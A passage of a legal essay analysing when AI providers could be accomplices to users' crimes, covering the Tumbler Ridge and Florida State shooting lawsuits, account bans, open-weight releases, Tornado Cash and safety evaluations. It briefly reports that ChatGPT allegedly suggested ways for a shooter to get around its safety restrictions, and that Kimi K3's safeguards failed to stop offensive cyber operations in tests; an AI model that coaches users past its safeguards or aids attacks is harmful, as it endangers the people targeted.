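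The dispute about Lehane could matter a lot to a jury deciding whether OpenAI behaved badly, but it matters less under the accomplice standards. If the investigators concluded that the threat was credible, the company had that knowledge through them, whoever made the final decision. If somebody overruled them to protect the company's image, that isn't purpose, because an executive worried about headlines doesn't want a customer to commit a massacre.

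### The ban and the second account

OpenAI's best answer to the claim that it aided the shooting is that a provider stops helping when it closes an account. An accomplice must have the guilty state of mind at the time of the help. Any help ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar before June 2025 came before the company's staff had reviewed her conversations, and they closed her account after the review. OpenAI could have both known and helped only in the days between the review and the ban, and the plaintiffs would need evidence of what ChatGPT told her in those days.

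The second account complicates this, because ChatGPT started helping her again. OpenAI says that it learned of this account only after the shooting. If that is true, OpenAI knew in the summer of 2025 that she was dangerous but didn't know that the apparently new user was the same person, so it didn't knowingly assist her. British Columbia, which has filed its own suit, alleges that OpenAI only deactivated the first account when it should have blocked her permanently. That is an allegation of carelessness, which a court can deal with as negligence.

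The result could easily be different for a provider that checks for returning users. OpenAI said in April 2026 that a ban may include closing the same user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Suppose a provider's software compares phone numbers and payment cards, and is right nine times in ten when it links a new account to a banned one. If nearly nine in ten of the people banned for planning violence really were planning it, as in the example above, about eight in ten linked accounts belong to someone who was planning violence. An automatic match with a banned user can be far stronger evidence than the original flag was, because people have already investigated this user. An employee who sees the match and leaves the account open is in a position close to that of the manager in case B.

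A manager who forbids staff to check whether new accounts belong to banned users is wilfully blind only if he believes that a particular banned user has probably come back, which may be true if most banned users do. Even wilful blindness wouldn't amount to purpose. The specific direction test isn't met either, because the provider gives the returning user the same service as everyone else and doesn't know who she is.

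### Failing to warn

The plaintiffs' best-documented complaint is that OpenAI didn't call the police. Bond reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for this. A provider is liable for not reporting a customer only if it had a legal duty to do so. Otherwise it is a bystander, like the social media companies in *Taamneh*. Continuing to serve the customer, however, is an act of help, so liability then depends only on the provider's state of mind.

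California's Supreme Court recognised such a duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the university in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he did. The court held that a therapist who learns that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Even so, the claim was for negligence, and nobody treated the psychologist as an accomplice to murder.

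There are reasons to extend this duty to AI providers. Some people confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and a provider with an investigations team may be the only organisation that has noticed the danger. OpenAI had also set up its own procedure for referring threats to the police, and courts sometimes hold that a person who takes on a protective task must perform it with care. But a provider doesn't treat its users, usually has no named victim to warn, and deals with a billion people. In the earlier flagging example, if the provider reported everyone confirmed by a single quick reading, the police would receive about twelve reports for each real planner. A duty that began only after a full investigation would be much easier to justify, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI had reached that stage.

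Unlike accomplice law, negligence also requires proof that the failure made a difference. The court would have to consider whether the police would have acted in June 2025 on a report about some conversations, and whether that would have prevented a shooting eight months later. OpenAI has made this part of its argument that the suits belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions arguing that the cases involve British Columbia's policing, mental health treatment, gun laws and schools. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports the company's claim that a California court can't subpoena much of the evidence about causation.

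British Columbia disagrees that the cases belong in its own courts. It sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September, and its attorney general argued that the alleged decision not to report the threat was made at the company's headquarters. The province is seeking the costs of recovering from the attack, including a new school, and an order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

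The court had not ruled on the motions to dismiss by early December 2026, so no judge had yet decided whether the facts alleged amount to aiding and abetting or whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for tactical advice, guidance on making weapons and some identifying details. The logs will show what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, but evidence of what OpenAI's staff thought of the conversations will have to come from the staff's own messages and reports.

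Some plaintiffs have brought a claim that falls between failure to warn and aiding and abetting. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed by Edelson PC, which represents Tumbler Ridge families in separate cases, lists negligent entrustment as its first count. The usual example is a man who lends his car to a friend he can see is drunk. He is liable for his own carelessness in lending it, so the victim doesn't need to prove that he knew there would be a crash or wanted one. For a victim in case B, this is an easier claim than aiding and abetting, provided the court accepts that a company can "entrust" someone with access to a model.

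### Business customers and their users

With API access, the provider's customer is often another company that builds the model into its own product. If the customer runs a homework app for 200,000 pupils, for example, all their requests reach the provider under the app's account. The provider can read each request but can't tell which pupil wrote it, because only the customer has the names.

If the provider's reviewers confirm that a pupil is using the app to plan an attack on a school, the provider can have knowledge of the plan without knowing the pupil's name. A gun dealer who hears a customer say that he is going to shoot his wife knows enough, even if the dealer never learns who the customer is. But the provider may have no way to stop helping only this pupil. Some providers ask their business customers to attach an anonymous code to each end user's requests. If the app's operator does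 this, the provider can block the pupil's code, and a provider that doesn't block it is back in case B. Without codes, the provider can cut off all 200,000 pupils, rely on the app's operator to act, or tighten the model's refusals for the whole app, which would help without identifying anyone.

A provider that promptly warns the app's operator and gives it a chance to act has a good defence even under a knowledge standard, at least in a court that considers whether the help was reasonable, as the English statute of 2007 requires for its own offences. If the operator ignores the warning and the provider continues the service, the defence weakens over time. Learned Hand's opinion in *Peoni* would protect the provider in both cases, because Peoni also dealt only with an intermediary. The *Perišić* judges would probably protect it too, because the operator is a lawful organisation that serves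 mostly honest pupils.

The app's owner might instead be dishonest, reselling the model to fraudsters and charging extra for prompts that get past the safeguards. Once the provider's staff know this, the customer looks like the recipient in the *Lafarge* case, an organisation that does nothing but commit crimes. French judges would probably convict the provider on that knowledge, and its conduct might also meet the specific direction test. Under a purpose standard, the provider would still avoid liability if it treated this customer like any other.

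Some business customers also insist that the provider keep no record of their requests. This is not suspicious when a hospital does it to protect its patients. But if a provider stopped recording one customer's requests after its own abuse team had complained about that customer, it would be deliberately avoiding confirmation of a suspicion, much as Pentalpha did by keeping silent with its patent lawyer.

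### Whose knowledge an answer shows

So far the provider's knowledge has depended on a person reading something. But a model processes every message and composes an answer to it. If the answer shows that the model "understood" what the user was planning, a plaintiff will want to argue that the company knew about the plan too.

Florida is the first place where prosecutors have opened an investigation based on this idea. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University, and prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with the murders. In April 2026, after prosecutors had examined Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person," he said, "it would be facing charges for murder." His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation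 into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites the state's law on principals, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it.

ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to charge OpenAI or somebody who works there. The main obstacle is the state of mind that the law requires, which the announcement doesn't mention. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires that the defendant consciously intended the crime to be done, which is a purpose standard. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting at the university. The state subpoenaed the company's policies on threats, its training materials, its organisation charts and a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT. These may show who was responsible for handling threats and how carefully they did it, but they are much less likely to show that anyone meant to help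 Ikner.

By early December 2026, Florida had brought no charges against OpenAI. Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier has proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. His proposal suggests some doubt about the existing penalties.

OpenAI's defence, given by a spokeswoman quoted in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026), is that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" containing information widely available on the internet and didn't encourage anything illegal. This is a weak reply to the charge of helping, because in criminal law, as in *Tally*, help counts even if the principal could have managed without it. It is a better reply on state of mind, because a tourist and a gunman might both ask when a museum is most crowded, and a correct answer to either isn't evidence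 of what anyone knew.

Now suppose that, an hour earlier in the same conversation, the gunman had written that he wanted to kill as many people as possible. That message is still in the model's input when it tells him that Saturday afternoons are busiest. The answer is plainly the company's help. A company that offers the public a machine to answer questions can't easily disown the answers. Air Canada tried to in 2024, after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. It suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. But the passenger's claim was for negligent misstatement, so he didn't have to show that anyone at Air Canada knew the answer was wrong.

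Knowledge is harder to attribute to a company through its software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a trading program sold a cryptocurrency at about 250 times its market price. The sale could be undone only if the seller had known that the buyers were making a mistake. Because the program did what its author had written it to do, the judges looked at what he knew from the time he wrote it until the sale. He hadn't known of any mistake, so the seller won.

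A court applying the same approach to ChatGPT would ask what the engineers who trained the model knew. They had never heard of Ikner. They knew at most that the model sometimes gives dangerous people useful answers, which is general awareness. The comparison isn't perfect, because B2C2's programmer chose the absurd price as a fallback, while nobody at OpenAI chose any particular sentence that ChatGPT writes. That makes it even harder to show that the engineers had guilty knowledge.

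A plaintiff could answer that this rewards companies for replacing people with software. If a human assistant had read the gunman's message and then told him when the museum was busiest, the assistant's knowledge would count as the employer's. It seems odd that the knowledge should not count when a model does the same job. The argument is strongest for the software that polices accounts. OpenAI's detection tools include reasoning models, which can write assessments in plain English. Suppose one writes "this user is probably planning an attack on his school", and the company has authorised it to close accounts without asking anyone. If the model leaves the account open, the company can hardly say it had no view of the user, because it had delegated that judgment to the model.

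Courts probably should not treat the assessment as knowledge. Accomplice liability makes a helper guilty of the principal's crime because a person chose to help despite what he knew, and here nobody made that choice. A company that lets such warnings pile up unread, or relies on a system that does not act on them, has been careless or reckless in designing its product, and the victims can sue for that. The exception is when a manager knows what the assessments contain and decides to do nothing about them, because a person has then made the choice that accomplice liability requires.

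A provider is easily cleared under the purpose standard, because a model's answers, however well they fit the user's plan, don't show that anybody at the company wanted the plan to succeed. Specific direction, as a test of the act, could be easier to satisfy against an AI provider than against a man who sent thousands of rifles to an army. In *Perišić*, the appeal judges looked for help tailored to the crimes, and a model tailors every answer to the request. A plan of attack written for a user has no more general use than the armourer's converted shells. But the tribunal also required knowledge, and the provider doesn't have it if nobody has read the conversation.

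The Tumbler Ridge logs may be a harder example. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) mentions an earlier report in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had suggested ways for Van Rootselaar to avoid its safety restrictions. If an OpenAI employee had done that, it would be strong evidence of purpose, like the Backpage employees' advice on how to word an advertisement. The same advice from a model is strong evidence of a defect, because the company spent money building those restrictions and didn't want anyone to get around them.

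The civil suits over the Florida shooting are mostly about defects and warnings. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers. In September the state asked a judge to halt development of new OpenAI models until the company adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The state's claims concern the company's own conduct, so it doesn't need to prove what anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner.

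Victims have sued separately in federal court. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of these suits, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In motions against three of the suits, described in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective product. If the facts support the first argument, it would defeat an aiding-and-abetting claim under any standard discussed here. The product argument matters more to the victims, because a product claim could succeed without proof of knowledge.

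### The stages side by side

The table covers only liability for aiding and abetting, and assumes that the user goes on to commit the crime. A provider that is not liable for aiding and abetting may still be liable for negligence or a defective product. The last column combines specific direction with knowledge, as the Yugoslav tribunal did.

| Stage | What the provider knows | Knowledge standard | Purpose standard | Specific direction |
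|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Some users are criminals | Not liable | Not liable, unless it recruits criminals | Not liable, unless it recruits criminals |
| Model answers, nobody reads | Nothing about this user | Not liable, unless courts attribute the model's "knowledge" to the company | Not liable | Direction arguable, but no knowledge |
| Software flags the account | About a one in a thousand chance, on the figures above | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
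| Staff confirm a planned crime, account stays open | This user's plan | Liable | Probably not liable without special help, stake or encouragement | Uncertain: depends on whether a court looks at the answers or at the whole service |
| Provider bans the user, doesn't tell police | The plan, but it has stopped helping | Not liable without a legal duty to warn | Not liable | Not liable |
| User returns, provider doesn't notice | That a dangerous person exists, not that this is her account | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
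| User returns, staff see the match and do nothing | Probably the same person with the same plan | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Uncertain |
| Unnamed end user of an honest business | That somebody there plans a crime | Probably not liable if it alerts the business and the business acts; at risk if it ignores continued misuse | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| Business that serves only criminals | The nature of the business | Liable | Probably not liable if it gets the same terms as everyone | Probably liable |

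## Applying the standards to open weights

A provider that publishes its model's weights goes through almost none of these stages. Users don't need an account to run the model, so the provider has no conversations to flag and no access to cut off. Once a fraudster has downloaded the files, he can write his letters on his own laptop, and the provider will probably never learn about him.

A provider that publishes open weights has finished helping a user when the download ends. Learning a year later that the user committed fraud does not make the provider an accomplice. Liability depends on what the provider knew and wanted when the user downloaded the files. At that point, the provider usually knows a lot about what the model can do but nothing about who will use it.

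Case B, in which the provider learns about one particular fraudster, is therefore rare with open weights, but possible. Suppose the fraudster complains on the developers' bug report page that the model won't imitate letters from a certain bank. An employee who ignores him gives him no further help, and can't take the files back anyway. But if the employee explains how to get around the refusal, the employee has helped an identified person with a fairly obvious plan, and a prosecutor could use the reply as evidence of purpose.

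### A German study of downloadable models

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, in their study of AI-made child abuse images discussed earlier, analysed open weights in the most detail. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed hypothetical scenarios designed by computer scientists, then met to settle their disagreements. In the baseline scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose model that makes realistic images. The model has state-of-the-art safeguards, but its terms of use don't mention child abuse images. A user in Germany downloads it and deliberately makes illegal images on his own computer.

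The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model can be liable for aiding the user, but only if that person acted with at least conditional intent. In the baseline scenario, the person responsible for the model probably isn't liable, because good safeguards can reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates.

The study's rule that a downloadable model's safeguards must be up to date at the time of the download can worsen a developer's legal position even if he does nothing. Suppose he publishes a model in January with the best safeguards available, and by December other researchers have invented better ones. A user who downloads the same files in December gets outdated safeguards. To protect himself, the developer would have to replace the files or take them down, which is difficult if he has put them in a scientific archive designed to keep everything unchanged.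 He has no control over copies that other people have uploaded elsewhere, and for those a court would probably look first at whoever keeps them online.

A ban in the terms of use, which the study treats as possible evidence of foresight, is even less useful to a publisher than to a host, because a publisher rarely discovers breaches and, unlike a host, has no account to close. A developer's experience can also count against it. The study argues that people who know the technology well can't easily claim they trusted that nobody would misuse it.

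The study's advice to prefer hosting over publishing weights is sound in a country where conditional intent is enough for liability, because an expert publisher may already have foreseen the crimes that a host would learn about. The advice is much more doubtful under a knowledge standard, because a host may learn of a particular user's crime and a publisher almost never does.

Publishing weights would usually not be wilful blindness, even if a prosecutor argued that the company did it to avoid knowing about users' crimes. Wilful blindness requires avoiding knowledge of a particular fact, and on the day of release there is usually no particular user whose plans the company could be avoiding learning about.

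The study may also overstate the risk to publishers. The German doctrine of neutral acts protects people who offer everyone the same service and merely think a crime possible, and a publisher can't recognise any downloader as a likely criminal. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider. They do mention a discouraging precedent from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached child abuse images through its internet service. A higher court later overturned the conviction. The question also matters to developers abroad, since German prosecutors may pursue this kind of offence even if foreigners commit it in another country.

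### When someone else changes the model

Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and publish the result. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that if a criminal then uses the altered version, liability for aiding him shifts "primarily" to whoever last modified the model, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. An original developer who makes the changes himself remains responsible for both versions.

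They also warn researchers that the original developer may still be liable after a third party changes the model. Both statements can be true if the shift is in what a prosecutor can prove, and not a rule that clears the developer. In that case it should matter what the third party changed. If he trains a harmless model on illegal images, he has added the dangerous ability himself, and the original developer has contributed little to the crime. But if he only removes the model's refusals, the developer had already put the ability there, or at least left it there.

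Even then, the developer is usually two steps from the crime and knows neither the person who altered the model nor the person who used it. The developer resembles Peoni, who sold counterfeit notes to one man and was not an accomplice when another man tried to pass them. Peoni's position was worse, because he knew his notes were fake. A knowledge standard would also protect most developers here, unless they knew what a particular modifier was planning and helped anyway.

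The intent of someone who modifies a model is often easier to judge, because the changes are evidence of what he wanted. Small add-on files that teach an image model to produce child abuse material circulate on the darknet, and according to the study, their makers' intent is clear. A person who removes the refusals from a general-purpose model and offers it to everyone is harder to judge, since novelists and security testers also want models that don't refuse. If he advertises the model to card thieves, he is in the same position as the provider in case C.

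The operators of model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai can read the descriptions of uploaded models and delete the files. If a site's staff confirm that a model exists only for fraud and leave it online, they know much more than the original developer and have a better chance of preventing the next download.

### Looking for purpose in a release

Without messages between the provider and a criminal, prosecutors who must prove purpose have to rely mainly on evidence about the release, such as the training data, the advertising, the safeguards and the company's internal discussions. Just Security's guide suggests that building or marketing a model to be particularly suited to misuse could be evidence of purposeful help, as could a strategy of attracting criminals as customers.

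Training data is ambiguous evidence of purpose. A company that trains its model on thousands of scam letters may want it to write scams or to recognise them. Missing safeguards are ambiguous too, and under the *Grokster* footnote a failure to prevent misuse isn't enough by itself. Researchers regularly publish models that were never trained to refuse anything. Even a company that hosts a version that refuses to write scam letters and publishes one that writes them may have an innocent explanation. The hosted version may depend on separate filters that run on the company's own computers and can't be built into the weights. An email proposing to drop the safeguards because "our biggest users are in the carding forums" would be far stronger evidence of purpose than the missing safeguards.

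### Neutral tools and the Tornado Cash case

American federal prosecutors have publicly committed to something close to a purpose standard for software developers. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency industry audience that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be responsible when others misuse those tools (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He added that someone who contributes code to an open-source project is not criminally liable without a specific intent to assist a crime or join a conspiracy.

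This would cover most publishers of weights, but not the provider in case C, who has criminal intent. Galeotti was talking about digital assets, and his speech on charging policy doesn't bind courts or state prosecutors, such as those investigating OpenAI in Florida. A later administration could also change the policy. Still, he described the law as "technology neutral", and Just Security's guide infers that the department is less likely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent.

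Fifteen days before the speech, a New York jury had convicted Roman Storm, a software developer who co-founded Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace who paid whom. Its core programs ran on a public blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, and from 2020 the founders could no longer alter or stop them. In this respect, Tornado Cash is the closest software case to published weights.

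Prosecutors said that Tornado Cash had moved more than $1 billion in criminal money, including hundreds of millions of dollars from the Ronin hack, which the FBI publicly attributed to North Korea's Lazarus Group. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, Storm knew that criminals were using the service and kept providing it, even after the FBI had named the hackers. The jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025), could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

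The prosecutors' account of the conviction is based on what Storm knew. American law makes it an offence to transmit money known to come from a crime, so they didn't have to prove that he wanted the hackers to succeed. The verdict would make sense if all the jurors believed he knew about the criminal money but some doubted he had joined the criminals. This is only a guess, because deadlocked jurors don't explain themselves.

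Storm also did much more than publish a program. He and his co-founders paid for infrastructure that the service needed, promoted it and cashed out over $12 million in profits. He could see stolen money arriving because the blockchain was public, whereas no public ledger records what a downloaded model writes on somebody's laptop. A developer who only publishes weights is therefore in a much better position than Storm was. The developer's position is closer to Storm's if they also run a paid support service and keep helping customers after learning that those customers use the model for crime.

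In his speech, Galeotti promised not to approve "new" charges under the provision on transmitting criminal money where software is truly decentralised, solely automates transactions between users and gives nobody else control of their assets. The promise did not affect Storm's existing conviction, and prosecutors later asked to retry him on the two unresolved charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla has set the retrial for 26 April 2027. The two charges carry a maximum of 40 years. In late August 2026 she had not yet decided Storm's motion for acquittal, which the lawyers had argued in April. She must also sentence him for his existing conviction, which carries up to five years.

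Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox* to the judge. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowingly serving music pirates did not make an internet provider liable. This may help them with the two conspiracy charges, which require him to have agreed to a crime. It helps less with the existing conviction, because the offence of transmitting criminal money is based on knowledge, and *Cox* was a civil copyright case.

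Storm has also complained that Chainalysis, a company that helped the government build its case, earned fees in 2022 by running a service that helped people withdraw money from Tornado Cash privately. This is a fair point against basing liability on general awareness alone, because a firm that traces criminal cryptocurrency for a living presumably knew that criminals used the mixer, though it doesn't prove Storm's innocence.

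### Safety reports as evidence of knowledge

Developers and governments often test a model for dangerous abilities before its weights are released, so a publisher may have a written account of what criminals could do with it. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI was planning to publish K3's weights by 27 July. In it, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

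In one of their tests, K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

If a hacker used K3 to break into a dentist's computers, a prosecutor could use the assessment to show that Moonshot had known such an attack was possible. But the assessment contains nothing about the hacker or the dentist, so it is strong evidence of general awareness, as in case A, but not of specific knowledge. Moonshot could not learn what any particular downloader was planning by testing the model further.

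Where recklessness or conditional intent is enough, a safety report is much more damaging to the company because it shows that the company knew of a risk. The report can also help the defence, which could argue that the risk was justified because K3 was much weaker than the leading American models. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, while they reached step 28.5. But those models were closed, and the testers had switched off their safeguards to measure their full abilities. A court deciding whether the release was justified would have to consider what a criminal could actually have used at the time. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, reached only step 11, so K3 gave attackers a model better at hacking than any they could previously download.

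The EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, so they would be wrong to think it safer not to test. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that such an assessment should reveal that a model can make illegal images, and that failing to comply with the Act could help to prove intent. A company that cancels a test because it expects a bad result may also be wilfully blind. A court could then treat it as knowing what the model can do, but that isn't knowledge of anyone's crime.

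The company's response to the report may matter more than the report itself. Delaying the release to fix the problem suggests that the company did not accept the risk. If a manager instead writes that the fix would cost too much, a German prosecutor would have some of the best available evidence that the company accepted it.

### The next version

Before releasing its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reduced the model's hacking skills by removing cyber-related material from the training data. It kept the model's general coding skills (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

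On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, and a similar version without the filtering solved 90.5 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's rival open model solved 85.7 per cent and K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, solved 33.3 per cent. The filtering therefore took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, but K3.1 Pro was still more than twice as successful as K3. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026.

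Filtering the training data suits open weights because it weakens the ability itself. A user who strips out a model's refusals gets the full ability back, but if the developer left out the relevant training material, the user must find some and pay for more training. Judging by the 81 per cent figure, this protection seems limited, since a model good at programming will learn a fair amount about breaking programs anyway.

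Under a purpose standard, the filtering is strong evidence for Moonshot, because a company that wanted hackers to succeed would be unlikely to discard useful training data. The filtering also makes it harder to argue that Moonshot accepted the risk, as conditional intent requires. A prosecutor would respond by comparing 33.3 with 81.0 and asking why the company would publish the model that is better at hacking at all.

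A developer's knowledge can be more specific when criminals have already used an earlier version of its model. Suppose a security firm reports that a named ring of fraudsters has used versions 1, 2 and 3 of an open model, each within a week of its release. The developer reads the report and then publishes version 4. It has good reason to think that an identified group will use the new model for an identified kind of crime. This is the closest that an ordinary publisher comes to case B.

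The provider in case B could close one account, but the publisher can't keep version 4 from the ring without keeping it from everyone. A strict knowledge standard would forbid any new version as long as the ring stayed in business. Few judges would accept that result. They could avoid it by holding that offering the same files to everyone is not enough help to this ring to make the publisher liable, which is close to what the U.S. Supreme Court suggested about gun makers in *Smith & Wesson*. An English court applying the 2007 statute on assisting crime could ask whether the publisher had acted reasonably.

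The changes between the versions would then matter. If the developer made version 4 refuse to write the kind of letters the ring sends, it responded in the only way it could. If it made the model better at imitating banks and mentioned this in the announcement, it would need a convincing lawful reason. If it left version 3 on its own download page after reading the report, it kept offering files it could easily have removed, even though copies would survive elsewhere.

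A developer that ignores warnings can also be liable for its own recklessness, without being anyone's accomplice. Just Security's guide uses the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two very large, aggressive dogs. After about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs, she still walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of murder, and California's Supreme Court later held that the conviction required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life. The guide suggests that a developer might be at risk if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent serious harm and chose not to add feasible safeguards. For a publisher of weights, the comparison applies mainly to the next release, because the earlier weights are already public by the time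 the warnings arrive.

### The test cases with open weights

In each case in the table, the provider publishes its model instead of hosting it, and the user goes on to commit a fraud. As before, the specific direction column also requires knowledge. Case B has three versions because a publisher can learn about a fraudster in different ways.

| Case | Knowledge standard | Purpose standard | Conditional intent | Specific direction |
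|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tests and news reports show that some unknown downloaders write scams | Not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable if safeguards are up to date at download; at some risk if they are missing | Not liable |
| B: provider identifies a fraudster after he has downloaded the model, and gives no more help | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable, unless it had already accepted the risk when he downloaded it | Not liable |
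| B: staff help the identified fraudster get round a refusal | Liable | Probably liable | Liable | Liable |
| B: provider publishes a new version, knowing that a named ring will probably use it | Liable on a strict reading, though courts would probably resist | Not liable without encouragement or special help | Uncertain: depends largely on the new safeguards | Probably not liable |
| C: provider advertises the weights to card thieves as a model that never refuses | Probably liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

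## Arguments for and against each standard

American federal judges have never settled whether an accomplice needs purpose or only knowledge, so it is unclear whether the provider in case B, which knowingly keeps serving a fraudster, would be liable. *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability* (Girgis 2013) quotes a list by the lawyer Baruch Weiss in which judges accept knowledge as enough in 1870, reject it in 1938, accept it in 1947 and reject it again in 1949. Later rulings are no more consistent. After so long, the disagreement is probably about more than precedent. Some of the arguments concern blame, and others concern how companies would behave under each rule.

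### Aiming at harm and foreseeing it

The oldest argument for a purpose standard comes from the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas. One pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill the people living next door. Another bombs the houses, hoping the deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender. Even if the same number die, the doctrine may permit the first raid but never the second, because the second pilot needs the deaths for his plan to work.

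A court convicts an accomplice of the principal's own crime. According to the argument about accomplices, this is fair only if the accomplice is about as much to blame as the principal, and a person who merely foresees a crime is less to blame than one who aims at it. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, gives the example of a bedridden employee who tells a known burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers for him. The burglar later goes back and steals the cash. The employee took a bad risk with his employer's money, but he wasn't trying to steal it.

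The second premise is doubtful, because courts can sentence accomplices and principals differently. In another of Kadish's examples, a father lends his car to a son he knows drives dangerously, and the son kills someone. Most people would blame the father less than the son, but Kadish thinks this justifies a lighter sentence, not an acquittal.

Principals can also be guilty without purpose. A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo is a murderer even if he regrets the passengers' deaths. It is odd to require a worse state of mind from the person who knowingly sold him the bomb. Hurd and Moore (2016), in *Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices*, would therefore treat complicity as a form of principal liability, so that the helper needs only the state of mind that the crime itself requires. James Stewart, who argued with Heller about specific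 direction, has proposed something similar for international crimes. Knowledge would generally be enough for murder, but Hurd and Moore would still require a helper in a theft to intend that the owner lose the property for good. Fraud is similar, so the provider in case B might well escape liability.

Double effect also helps that provider less than it seems to. The doctrine excuses a foreseen harm only if the good being pursued is important enough to justify it, and subscription revenue is a less important good than the first pilot's aim of winning a war. The doctrine can explain why the provider is less wicked than the fraudster, but not why it is innocent. A defender of the purpose standard can accept this and reply that the provider, being less guilty, should be liable for a lesser offence.

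### Responsibility for other people's choices

Kadish thinks the law's real reason for requiring intention is the belief that people are responsible for what they do themselves, not for what others freely decide to do. He illustrates this with a driver who takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter and kills a hitchhiker. The accident depended on a rainstorm, a sudden frost and a hitchhiker in the wrong place, but nobody blames the driver less for these coincidences. If it had depended on another person's decision to commit a crime, most people would blame him less.

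Kadish does not find this distinction rationally convincing, and he suspects that evolution gave us the feeling behind it. He still takes it seriously, because a law that strays too far from common moral feelings loses public support. The philosopher Christopher Kutz also bases complicity on intention, but he requires only that someone intend to play a part in what a group does together. A member of a bomber crew can share responsibility for a raid even if his own plane made no difference to it. The provider in case B knows about the fraudster's scheme but doesn't intend to play a part in it.

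The belief in separate responsibility is most persuasive about crimes that other people only might commit. Kadish describes it as a freedom from being restrained by wrongs that others "might commit". In case B, however, the provider's staff have read what the user intends to do. And if the fraudster's free choice separates the provider from the crime, it isn't obvious why wanting the fraud to succeed would reconnect the provider to it. Defenders of purpose answer that a helper who wants the crime has made it his own. That reasonably describes the provider in case C, but it doesn't show that knowing helpers have done nothing wrong.

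### Would sellers have to police their customers?

Many lawyers argue that the law should require purpose because they worry more about ordinary trade than about blame. If knowledge is enough for guilt, they say, cautious sellers will have to investigate their customers. Shopkeepers are bad at this, and honest customers will dislike the questions.

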